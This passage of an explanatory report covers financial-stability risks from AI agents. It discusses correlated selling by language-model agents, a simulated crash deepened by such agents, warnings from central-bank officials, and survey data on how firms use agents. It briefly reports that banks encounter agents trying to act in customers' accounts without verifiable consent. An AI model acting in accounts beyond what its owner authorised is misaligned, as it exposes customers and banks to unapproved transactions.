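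This is compatible with FRAIL, whose bank is in the middle range because it is sound only if enough depositors stay. It also means that other features of learning matter besides its speed, which determined whether runs persisted in Koh and colleagues' theory.

In a preliminary paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herd behavior and found that language models followed the crowd less than people did. But even without following each other, copies of one model may sell at the same moment because they read the same news in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

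Wang and Saxena's simulation shows how such similarity could worsen a market crash. They modeled a crash the size of the one that hit American markets in 2010, and adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard limits on losses, enforced outside the language model, removed the effect.

### Official warnings and actual use

In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar danger from agents that move a customer's money as soon as they notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his warning that if many customers used similar agents, bank runs could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks and regulators to respond. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that this concern extends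 to legitimate agents acting for their owners.

That month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in mid-2026 that AI agents used in trading could worsen market swings if they all respond to a trigger in the same way. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank is studying whether regulators should have automatic ways to halt trading. Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock* reports that the International Monetary Fund has raised the same concern about firms that rely on similar models and data.

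These are forecasts, and central banks are still gathering evidence for them. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also a partner in Project Logos, a simulated market in which central banks can watch language-model agents manage portfolios. The Bank for International Settlements, which launched the project, listed it as ongoing in June (BIS, 2026).

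The events officials have observed are much smaller. Barr said that large banks already encounter agents trying to act in customers' accounts and have no way to verify the customers' consent. Barr did not name the banks or say how many incidents had occurred, and knew of no large-scale autonomous trading by generative AI. None of these reports describes a bank run or market crash caused by AI agents.

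The use of agents is growing nevertheless. Business Quarter reports that in a survey of British financial firms published in October 2026, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. According to Wang and Saxena, the US brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents by September.

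The British survey covers agents that financial firms use, whereas a run on deposits would come mainly from customers' agents. Some institutions restrict these agents' access to accounts, which limits the danger for now. Deposit insurance limits it further. If an insurer guaranteed FRAIL's depositors their full unit, they would have no reason to run, because staying would never pay less than leaving. The closest real equivalent to FRAIL's bank is a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, where about 94% of deposits were uninsured.
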